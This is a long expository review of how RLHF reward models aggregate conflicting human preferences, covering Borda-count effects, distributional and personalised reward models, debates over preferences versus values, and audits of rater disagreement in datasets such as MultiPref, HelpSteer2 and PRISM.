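With more than two answers, the reward model also has to combine rankings that conflict. Suppose 55 raters rank A first, B second and C third, while 45 rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and everyone prefers B to C. If the developer has every pair compared equally often and minimises the loss, the rewards are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. B gets the highest reward although a majority prefers A to B. If the developer drops C, A gets the higher reward, by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

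| Pair | Raters' choices | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

With one number per answer, the model can't match all three percentages. Minimising the loss makes it match each answer's average win rate instead. Raters choose A in 55 per cent of its comparisons, and the model's predictions for A, 37 and 73 per cent, also average 55. B wins 72.5 per cent of its comparisons because everybody puts it ahead of C. An answer with a higher average gets a higher reward, so B's reward is higher than A's.

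Ranking options by their average success against the others is a voting method called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In its usual form, with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Here B gets 145 points, A 110 and C 45.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income, mood or instructions. When there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give each answer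 any score.

Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. A minority may be unable to afford college without it. Suppose 80 students find the information slightly annoying and 20 need it badly. The labels split 80 to 20, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The labels would split the same way if the 20 were only mildly curious.

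Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. Under mild conditions, however, standard training produces that ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context matters much more for some answers than for others, as income does for the grant. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on combining feedback from people who disagree, similarly finds that the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

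B may be a reasonable winner in the three-answer example, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. That suits a product that has to serve everybody, although critics say it can favour bland answers. A developer may apply the rule without having chosen it, which seems harder to defend. Some developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training, a seemingly minor step in cleaning the data. This leads to a different rule, which counts how many rivals each answer beats, and the chatbot would learn to give A instead of B.

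The share of answers that are C can also change which answer gets the highest reward, even when the raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose the developer draws answers at random from a language model, with A and B equally common. A gets the highest reward if C makes up less than 10 per cent of the draws, and B gets it if C makes up more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, examined how often this might matter, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups liked each option, then varied how often each option came up for comparison. This could change the ranking of the options in 306 questions and the top option in 136. These were survey answers rather than ratings of chatbots, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to invented examples.

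Voting theorists would reply that some such dependence is hard to avoid. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking and respect unanimous preferences. He proved that if such a rule also ranks A against B without regard to C, one person must dictate the result. Elections usually have a fixed list of candidates, though, while *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that in RLHF the possible answers form a vast space and the data change as the model does.

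Language models also produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each one counts as a separate competing answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone has to decide how to measure resemblance.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55 falsely ranked C above B, B would win only 45 per cent of its comparisons and A would get the highest reward.

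A further complication is that real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they apply one set of learned parameters to every answer. Changing one score therefore changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better.

### What training recovers

Pukdee and colleagues don't assume that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly. The preference information they find in the labels is the share of choices that went each way for each pair of answers compared. They prove that the formula can reproduce these shares exactly only if the odds multiply across pairs. If A beats B at odds of three to two and B beats C at the same odds, A has to beat C at nine to four, or about 69 per cent of the time. The three-answer example breaks this pattern,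 since B always beats C but A beats C only 55 per cent of the time.

They also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees the pattern. For each request, the developer independently draws the preferred answers from one source and the rejected answers from another. If the developer instead makes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent and the formula may not fit.

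If the pattern holds and the reward model is flexible enough to express it, minimising the loss with unlimited data recovers the correct share for every pair that raters compared. Otherwise, training settles on the closest approximation the formula allows, weighted towards the pairs compared most often. In simulations with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula fitted and 6.6 when it didn't.

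With less data, the choice of comparisons also affects how well a reward model judges new answers. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. The model trained on UltraFeedback comparisons picked the better answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the model trained on Anthropic's dataset. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the Anthropic dataset's emphasis on safety, which made its comparisons less similar to those in the test.

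*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, can avoid the poor fit in the three-answer example because it skips the scores and trains the language model directly on the predicted shares. It would choose A, which beats both of the other answers. It would not help in the deposit example, where the Bradley–Terry model already fits perfectly. Sixty per cent is the correct share for both the waverers and the divided raters, so any method that receives only those labels has to treat the two populations the same way. Distinguishing them requires recording more than the labels.

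### Ties, strength ratings and longer rankings

A "no preference" button would identify the 80 coin-tossers, but it wouldn't separate the waverers from the divided raters, because all of them would still choose A or B.

A pairwise label also discards how strongly a person prefers one answer, which strength ratings can record. In the college example, the 20 students could mark the answer about the grant as much better while the other 80 marked theirs as slightly better. Anthropic's interface already collected ratings like these. Numerical scores would be even more informative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary regression on such scores recovers the average benefit of each answer. In practice, this requires people to use the scale the same way, but one student's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". The developer still has to decide how many mild annoyances outweigh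 one student who can't pay for college.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit, but not to learn reliably how unequally people benefit. Two comparisons per person, or one with a strength rating, are enough to recover the full spread of preferences. The result about averages is compatible with the impossibility proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues because Ge and colleagues assume much more. Their model assumes that everyone judges answers by adding up the same features with different weights, and that the developer can find a pair of answers to test any combination of features. It also assumes that everyone's weights have the same overall size, which rules out some people caring more than others.

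Longer rankings show how one person's preferences fit together. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among three answers. They could form two camps with opposite rankings, or they could hold all six possible rankings in equal numbers. Full rankings would distinguish these cases, but pairwise shares would not. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers need three-way rankings when they can't observe a rater's type. OpenAI collected longer rankings, but the Bradley–Terry loss treats every pair as a separate comparison and ignores which pairs came from the same ranking.

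### Reward models that give a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs an average μ and a spread s for each answer. When raters prefer A to B, the loss for that comparison is

−ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a score drawn at random from A's range is higher than one drawn from B's. A second version divides the probability among a fixed set of scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also gives each answer a distribution, and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

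The method can reveal that a dataset mixes conflicting standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the version with averages and spreads on Anthropic's comparisons without marking which came from the helpfulness task and which from the harmlessness task. Differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data alone, but 53 per cent on the two combined.

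The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, requests written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25 per cent of cases. The version with a fixed set of scores did so in 32 per cent of cases, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom hundredth of its range. The improvement therefore came from their decision to avoid contested answers. With this rule, the model was only slightly worse than the ordinary one at picking helpful answers to ordinary requests (66 per cent correct against 68). The rule is sensible for harmful requests, but in the college example it might penalise information about the grant because students disagree about it.

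A range of scores doesn't show whether individual raters waver or disagree with each other, because both produce the same labels. A single pair doesn't determine the width of the range either. A 60–40 split fixes only the ratio of the gap between the average scores to their combined spread, at about 0.25, so a small gap with narrow ranges fits as well as a large gap with wide ones. The model has to estimate the spread from many other comparisons, and the result doesn't show who disagrees or why.

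### A separate reward for each rater

If the developer records who made each choice, the reward model can learn different scores for different people. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built such models because standard training averages over differences between people and serves some groups badly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a separate Bradley–Terry reward and tries to infer a new person's reward from a few example choices.

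This repairs the most serious loss in the deposit example, since the chatbot could give 60 people the short answer and 40 people the answer they can check. A smaller improvement may require less information. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard statistical methods can't use anonymous labels to estimate how much preferences vary between raters, but that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person makes an estimate possible.

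When one answer has to serve everybody, the developer must combine the separate rewards again. Shirali and colleagues recommend averaging them, but training towards the average is difficult for methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. They prove that if there are more than three types of rater, any loss these methods use that is guaranteed to reach the best average result must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the data.

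Averaging rewards across raters also requires a common scale, which pairwise choices don't provide. If a rater always picks A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a very large gap between their rewards for A and B, whether the preference is a trivial habit or a matter of conscience, because the formula measures how consistently people choose. Developers can limit the size of the rewards, but they then decide how much each person's preference counts. Shirali and colleagues call how to combine rewards a social and policy question, and say that nobody should treat the trained model as a true representation of what its users collectively want.

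A personal reward also cannot cover indirect stakeholders who never rate anything. For example, if a manager asks a chatbot to write a reference for a former employee, a reward model fitted to the manager's choices would reflect the manager's tastes and nothing from the employee.

A pairwise label also discards the reason for the choice. Conitzer and colleagues observed in 2024 that people find it natural to write comments and that these comments are informative about their values, but that developers couldn't use them directly for training with the methods of the time. They suggested that a language model could translate comments into formal data such as a partial ranking. In the deposit example, the ranking would record that 40 people put B first, but the developer would again lose the information about the chatbot that misled them unless they also kept the comments.

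## The argument over whether preferences can stand for values

Preference ratings leave out the rater's reasons, which does harm only if those reasons are worth having. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, without asking why, and some psychologists doubt that people can reliably explain their choices. Critics of preference-based training reply that a ranking without reasons is a poor substitute for a value, however accurately a developer measures it.

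### The case for comparisons

RLHF relies on people recognising good answers that they couldn't have written, and often they can't explain their choices. Someone who has just lost a parent may know at once which of two condolence letters feels right but be unable to say what is wrong with the other. An interviewer who keeps asking why may get a reason made up on the spot, whereas a rater only has to choose.

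Comparisons also tie people's answers to a particular case. Almost everyone favours honesty in general, but choosing between a frank letter of condolence and a gentle one that leaves something out shows how much honesty a person wants in such a letter. People also tend to answer general questions with slogans. Although it criticises preference-based methods, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people asked about their values in free text often write phrases such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police". Such phrases may show only which political side a person is on.

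A developer can add up thousands of choices without interpreting them, whereas the plaza researchers spent months deciding what people meant. Counting choices can also seem more respectful, since nobody tells the participants what they should have wanted.

### Revealed preference

The theory behind this position comes from economics. Weber's *Constructed Value?* says economists treat preference as something basic that choices reveal, an approach Paul Samuelson pioneered. If a shopper takes one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the economist records the first as preferred. A consistent shopper will then not take the second basket when the first is affordable. This rule is called the weak axiom of revealed preference. When someone's choices are consistent enough, an economist can give every option a number, called its utility, so that the person always appears to pick the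 option with the highest utility.

Real choices are less tidy, so AI researchers use a looser version in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify the most common form as Boltzmann rationality. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(kU), where U is its utility and k measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options this becomes

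P(A beats B) = e^(kU(A)) / (e^(kU(A)) + e^(kU(B))) = σ(k(U(A) − U(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with kU as the reward. Standard reward model training therefore relies on the economists' assumption that people choose what they want, apart from random error.

Choices alone can't confirm that assumption. If k and every U change sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so a person who tends to pick what they like leaves the same record as one who tends to pick what they dislike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second possibility. Nobody seriously believes that raters choose what they dislike, but the reason for rejecting the idea comes from knowing people rather than from the labels.

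Researchers were using human feedback to improve language systems before they described their goal as human values. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 that used human feedback to improve translation, dialogue and similar systems. All 22 aimed at preferences and none at human values. Some of the 50 later papers on large language models did aim at values, but Kirk and colleagues found it hard to separate the two aims. They also found that the methods often relied on the assumption that what people want is stable and much the same for everyone.

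### Whether people know why they choose

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reported the best-known evidence against trusting the reasons people give for their choices. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

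In another experiment, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions using general ideas about what causes what, as a bystander would, and that these explanations are right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. A rater who says they chose an answer because it was "more thorough" may likewise have chosen it because it was on the right.

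Nisbett and Wilson said they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their experiments therefore show that people can be badly mistaken, but not how often this happens in ordinary choices.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested ordinary choices more directly, in five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers compared these ratings with the actual weights, which they estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 is a perfect match. Excluding participants who used a single attribute, and so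 had an easy task, lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw the same choices were less accurate, which suggests that participants knew something about their decisions that an observer couldn't infer.

A student thesis by Farber (2026) compared 471 people's rankings of nine food attributes with the weights implied by 27 choices. The top attribute matched for only 12.9 per cent of people, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. However, 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatch may be measurement error.

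These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because participants in the study by Morris and colleagues reported on attributes the researchers had given them, while the people judging stockings missed an influence that hardly anyone would consider a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stockings experiment, similarly distinguishes knowing how one decided from knowing the psychological causes behind the process.

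The stockings experiment undermines comparisons at least as much as interviews. If the passers-by had been raters, their labels would have recorded a strong preference between identical products. In an interview, a researcher who hears that the right-hand pair has a finer weave can at least check the stockings and discover that the reason is false.

An interviewer may also want a justification more than a cause. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that reasons can justify an action even if they didn't cause it. The heart patient who associated a tattooed password with concentration camps may not have identified every cause of that dislike, but if the patient stands by the reason on reflection, the engineers have grounds to respect it.

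### Preferences as evidence and preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating the satisfaction of preferences as the goal of training, a view they call preferentism. They call preference a "thin" concept because it means only that one thing is better than another. Honesty, helpfulness and health are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it. Applying them takes reasoning. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, a person has to estimate what the recipient was trying to do and whether the act got them closer to it.

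They model a decision in three stages. Suppose a friend asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A person evaluates possible replies for honesty and kindness, weighs the two against each other in this situation, and then picks a reply. A pairwise label records only the pick, so it doesn't show that the same person might weigh honesty far more heavily if the friend were about to borrow against a house.

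People sometimes can't weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equal. If the options were equal, a small pay rise in the second country would make it the better one, but this person may remain just as torn. Utilities can't represent that state, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Forcing a rater to choose hides it, and a "no preference" button would mix people who see a tie with people who can't compare the options.

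Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this objection has limits. A single score can work well in narrow settings where people readily make trade-offs, such as quality against cost when they buy groceries or correctness against length when they want help with homework. But a general assistant also receives questions about marriage, faith and emigration, which fall outside these settings.

They also think that developers misdescribe what raters do. A judge at a dog show may dislike poodles and still give one first prize, because the job is to apply the standard for the breed. A rater who follows instructions about helpfulness and harmlessness is also judging how well an answer meets a standard. On this reading, RLHF already trains models towards standards and uses preferences as evidence about them. That weakens the objection that RLHF has the wrong target, but it also makes it more important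 who writes the standards, and so far companies have mostly written them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a model should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A good assistant, in their account, doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, helps with a hard choice without pretending that one option is best, and may refuse to harm others. In their hypothetical survey, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. These answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy, but the copyright holders also have a claim, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that giving them a veto might be justified. Such a veto would protect indirect stakeholders much as a value dam does.

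One objection is that stakeholders may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can run separate systems where these do little harm to others, and that agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. They would also let developers use norms that people *would* agree to. This last reply seems the weakest, because designers would again be imagining stakeholders' views instead of asking for them, and a company could easily conclude that everyone would have agreed with it.

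### Why free text may not be enough

Edelman and colleagues argue that asking people to write down their values fails, as ranking does, because neither format shows how values relate to each other. A ranking can't represent that somebody values honesty because it makes trust possible. People could write that reason down, but the format doesn't require it, and many contributions are as vague as "The AI should be fun". Even a sensible rule may leave unclear what a model should do. If a student asks for help with a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas, and each response could count as helpful.

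Critics also dispute the claim that comparisons need no interpretation. A developer could show people infinitely many pairs. To find out whether someone values integrity, the developer has to know that it can be tested by a choice between telling the truth and being kind, or between keeping a promise and giving in to pressure, so the developer's idea of integrity shapes the data before anyone makes a choice.

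Edelman and colleagues recommend *thick models of value*, which specify what form a value must take but don't list the correct ones. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people build sentences but not what they say. One such model counts something as a value only if a person uses it to make choices and doesn't want it merely as a means to something else. "Acquiring wealth" would fail this test, so an interviewer would ask what the wealth was for. Another approach is to look for a value that explains when each of two conflicting values should give way. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, might settle on respect for the listener.

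In one example, participants consider how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. People asked for their values might write "pro-life" or "pro-choice", but if asked what they would attend to in choosing their words, they might mention kindness or support, which both sides can accept. Somebody who believes that abortion is killing could fairly object that this format has removed the conviction that matters most to them. A format meant to exclude slogans can also exclude disagreement, and its designer has to decide which is which. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

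Interviews in value sensitive design already supply some of this structure. Their transcripts are free text, but the follow-up questions show which reasons support which judgments.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 alignment papers and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for them. The second figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the sample began with four influential papers, including those on InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, and grew by adding papers that cited them. Work on RLHF was therefore bound to feature heavily.

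Some of Smart and colleagues' other findings are less reliable. They classed 66 per cent of the papers as having a thin idea of values and 3 per cent as having a thick one, but annotators agreed on that question only 53 per cent of the time (kappa 0.24), compared with 86 per cent (kappa 0.47) on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. If researchers can't reliably recognise a thick account of values in a paper, they may also find it hard to collect one from the public.

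### Preferences that depend on the question

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed evidence that people often don't have anything definite to report, although both sides of this argument tend to assume that they do. He quoted an old joke in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thought that preferences, similarly, often don't exist until people are asked for them.

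The main evidence comes from bets. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs such as this one, in chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

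*Average gains calculated from the odds that Slovic reports.*

Gamblers chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, as did 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet. An experimenter can keep taking money from someone who prefers the safer bet but prices the long shot higher, by selling them the long shot at their high price, swapping it for the safer bet, and buying that back at their low price.

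The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments intended to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the preference reversals persisted. Another team raised the stakes and used pairs of bets with different average values. They still found many reversals, so the effect isn't limited to bets of equal average value.

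A later study by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced 90 per cent of the reversals to the change of method and 10 per cent to circular preferences. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amount a bet could win. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like restaurant dinners and cinema passes, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Slovic cautions that these findings do not show that the choice is a person's true preference and the price a mistake.

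For developers, this means that pairwise choices and numerical scores may rank the same answers differently even if every rater is careful and sincere. Interviewers have the same problem. The heart patients, for example, gave conflicting answers to two general questions about security. Asking people why they hold a view doesn't remove the problem, because the question may lead them to form one. Participants in the plaza study who imagined the screen in one apartment and then in thousands of homes may have been working out their opinion as they went.

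Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. A constructed preference therefore isn't necessarily arbitrary, but the conditions under which people form it matter. A judgment like the heart patients', formed after discussing a model of each system, seems a better guide to design than a quick click, though an interviewer has more opportunities to influence it.

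Researchers eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. Those traders may have learned what they wanted, or they may only have learned to be consistent to avoid the losses. Paid raters rarely get this much feedback, since the answer they choose seldom affects them.

### What evidence could settle

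Several of these disputes depend on facts that researchers could test. If reasons matter for prediction, a model given people's choices and reasons should predict their choices in unfamiliar cases better than a model given only the choices. If it doesn't, the reasons may still be worth respecting, but developers would lose a practical argument for collecting them. Researchers could also have the same people compare answers, score them and discuss them in interviews, then show them any conflicts and see which judgment they keep. To test the hope that norms are easier to agree on than rankings, researchers could give opposed groups both tasks.

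Other questions would remain after any number of studies. An experiment can show that people refuse to rank freedom against security, but it can't establish whether the two are incomparable or have a correct ranking that people haven't found. It also can't determine how much a user's enjoyment should count against a copyright holder's objection.

A third difficulty is that people adapt their preferences to what is available, a point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A woman who has never had the chance to study may tell an interviewer that she doesn't want to, give a sincere reason, and choose the same way on a rating page. Both methods would then record the same preference, but a developer would still have to decide whether an assistant should mention an evening course to her.

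## What audits of preference datasets show about raters

When two raters pick different answers, they may want different things, or one of them may have misread something or had no real preference. Developers have often assumed that one rater made a mistake. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, describes a method that assumes every comparison has one true preference and estimates how reliably each rater finds it. Researchers have tested this assumption by auditing existing preference data collected by companies and universities.

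### Agreement rates

Early papers on RLHF reported disagreement as a single number, such as the 73 per cent agreement among OpenAI's raters or the 63 per cent between Anthropic's workers and its researchers. The two companies chose their raters differently. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic looked for good writers, according to Lodoen and Orchard's *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). OpenAI's screening may not have inflated its figure, because a separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time.

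Researchers did no better than raters at agreeing with each other. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed 73 per cent of the time. Their agreement was about 65 per cent on the hardest comparisons, 80 per cent on the easiest and 95 per cent on those they had discussed. In those discussions, they may have pointed out things that others had missed, or simply given way.

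Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same agreement rate, just as they can produce the same 60–40 split. Two raters would agree 73 per cent of the time if each picked the more popular answer in 84 per cent of cases. They would also agree 73 per cent of the time if all raters gave the same answer on 46 per cent of the pairs and chose at random on the rest.

### What raters disagree about

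*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreements between raters in two datasets built mostly from requests that real users had sent to chatbots. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and could call a tie or say whether the better answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The datasets' creators had published only combined labels and had left the most disputed pairs out of HelpSteer2, so outsiders couldn't do this audit until the creators agreed to release each rater's judgments. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges all creators of preference datasets to do the same.

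Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, raters diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers on 11 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one.

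| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request that the answers read differently | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
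| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

*Share of diverging pairs, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual taste or unclear requests. In one disputed pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. In another, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. When raters disagree over pairs like these, neither has made a mistake.

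This is good evidence that the usual assumption is wrong, but weaker evidence about why any particular rater chose as they did. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately on them (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). Someone who chose the long answer about necklaces may have wanted its advice on matching a person's style, and would have been happy with the same advice in 60 words. The audit also used one judgment per rater for each pair, so it can't distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who would change their own choices if asked again.

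Some disagreements between raters arise only because they must pick a single best answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not and to give a brief reason. The paper's example of the problem is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak included. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts, and for 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more participants.

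That percentage is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80 per cent of prompts would have passed the same test. The written reasons are better evidence, because they show that people accepted some of the less popular answers on coherent local or practical grounds.

### What reward models do with contested pairs

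A reward model should give a smaller lead to an answer that 60 per cent of raters prefer than to one that everybody prefers. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models mostly fail to do this. One model, trained on combined scores from HelpSteer2, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on which was better. The gap was 1.34 points when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most raters judged the answers equal.

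Training on every rater's label instead of the combined labels made models less decisive in general, but no better at recognising disputes. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a strongly contested pair as more contested than another pair, where guessing would succeed half the time. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that predict a range of rewards scored between 0.58 and 0.65 when the researchers also trained them on ties and the strength of preferences.

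Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. One picked a winner in 74 per cent of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about the same as the 73 per cent for pairs on which raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses a language model as judge. For 21 of these prompts, some answers complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. A company whose model refused whenever some users would want a refusal would score lower because of that policy.

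### Whether raters agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people make the same choices twice. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. They kept their first choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better.

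The participants were direct stakeholders judging answers to their own questions, so the changes can't come from guessing what a stranger wanted. With only ten people the percentages are rough, but they suggest that even strong preferences aren't all stable. Some pairs with strong preferences on both sides may therefore not reflect a lasting split.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should establish whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse. When Converse's respondents got the same political questions again months later, many gave answers that were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds:

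- A *non-attitude* is a rating from someone who has no preference but has to enter something.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms on the spot, as in the experiments with bets.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from confusion, carelessness or a badly designed task.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, though the rater may still be making up their mind.

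The researchers looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers out of 100. They used a program to search for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They then narrowed the inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the message, answer and model were the same. The scores in these pairs differed by an average of 35 points.

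| Kind of rating | Cases | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
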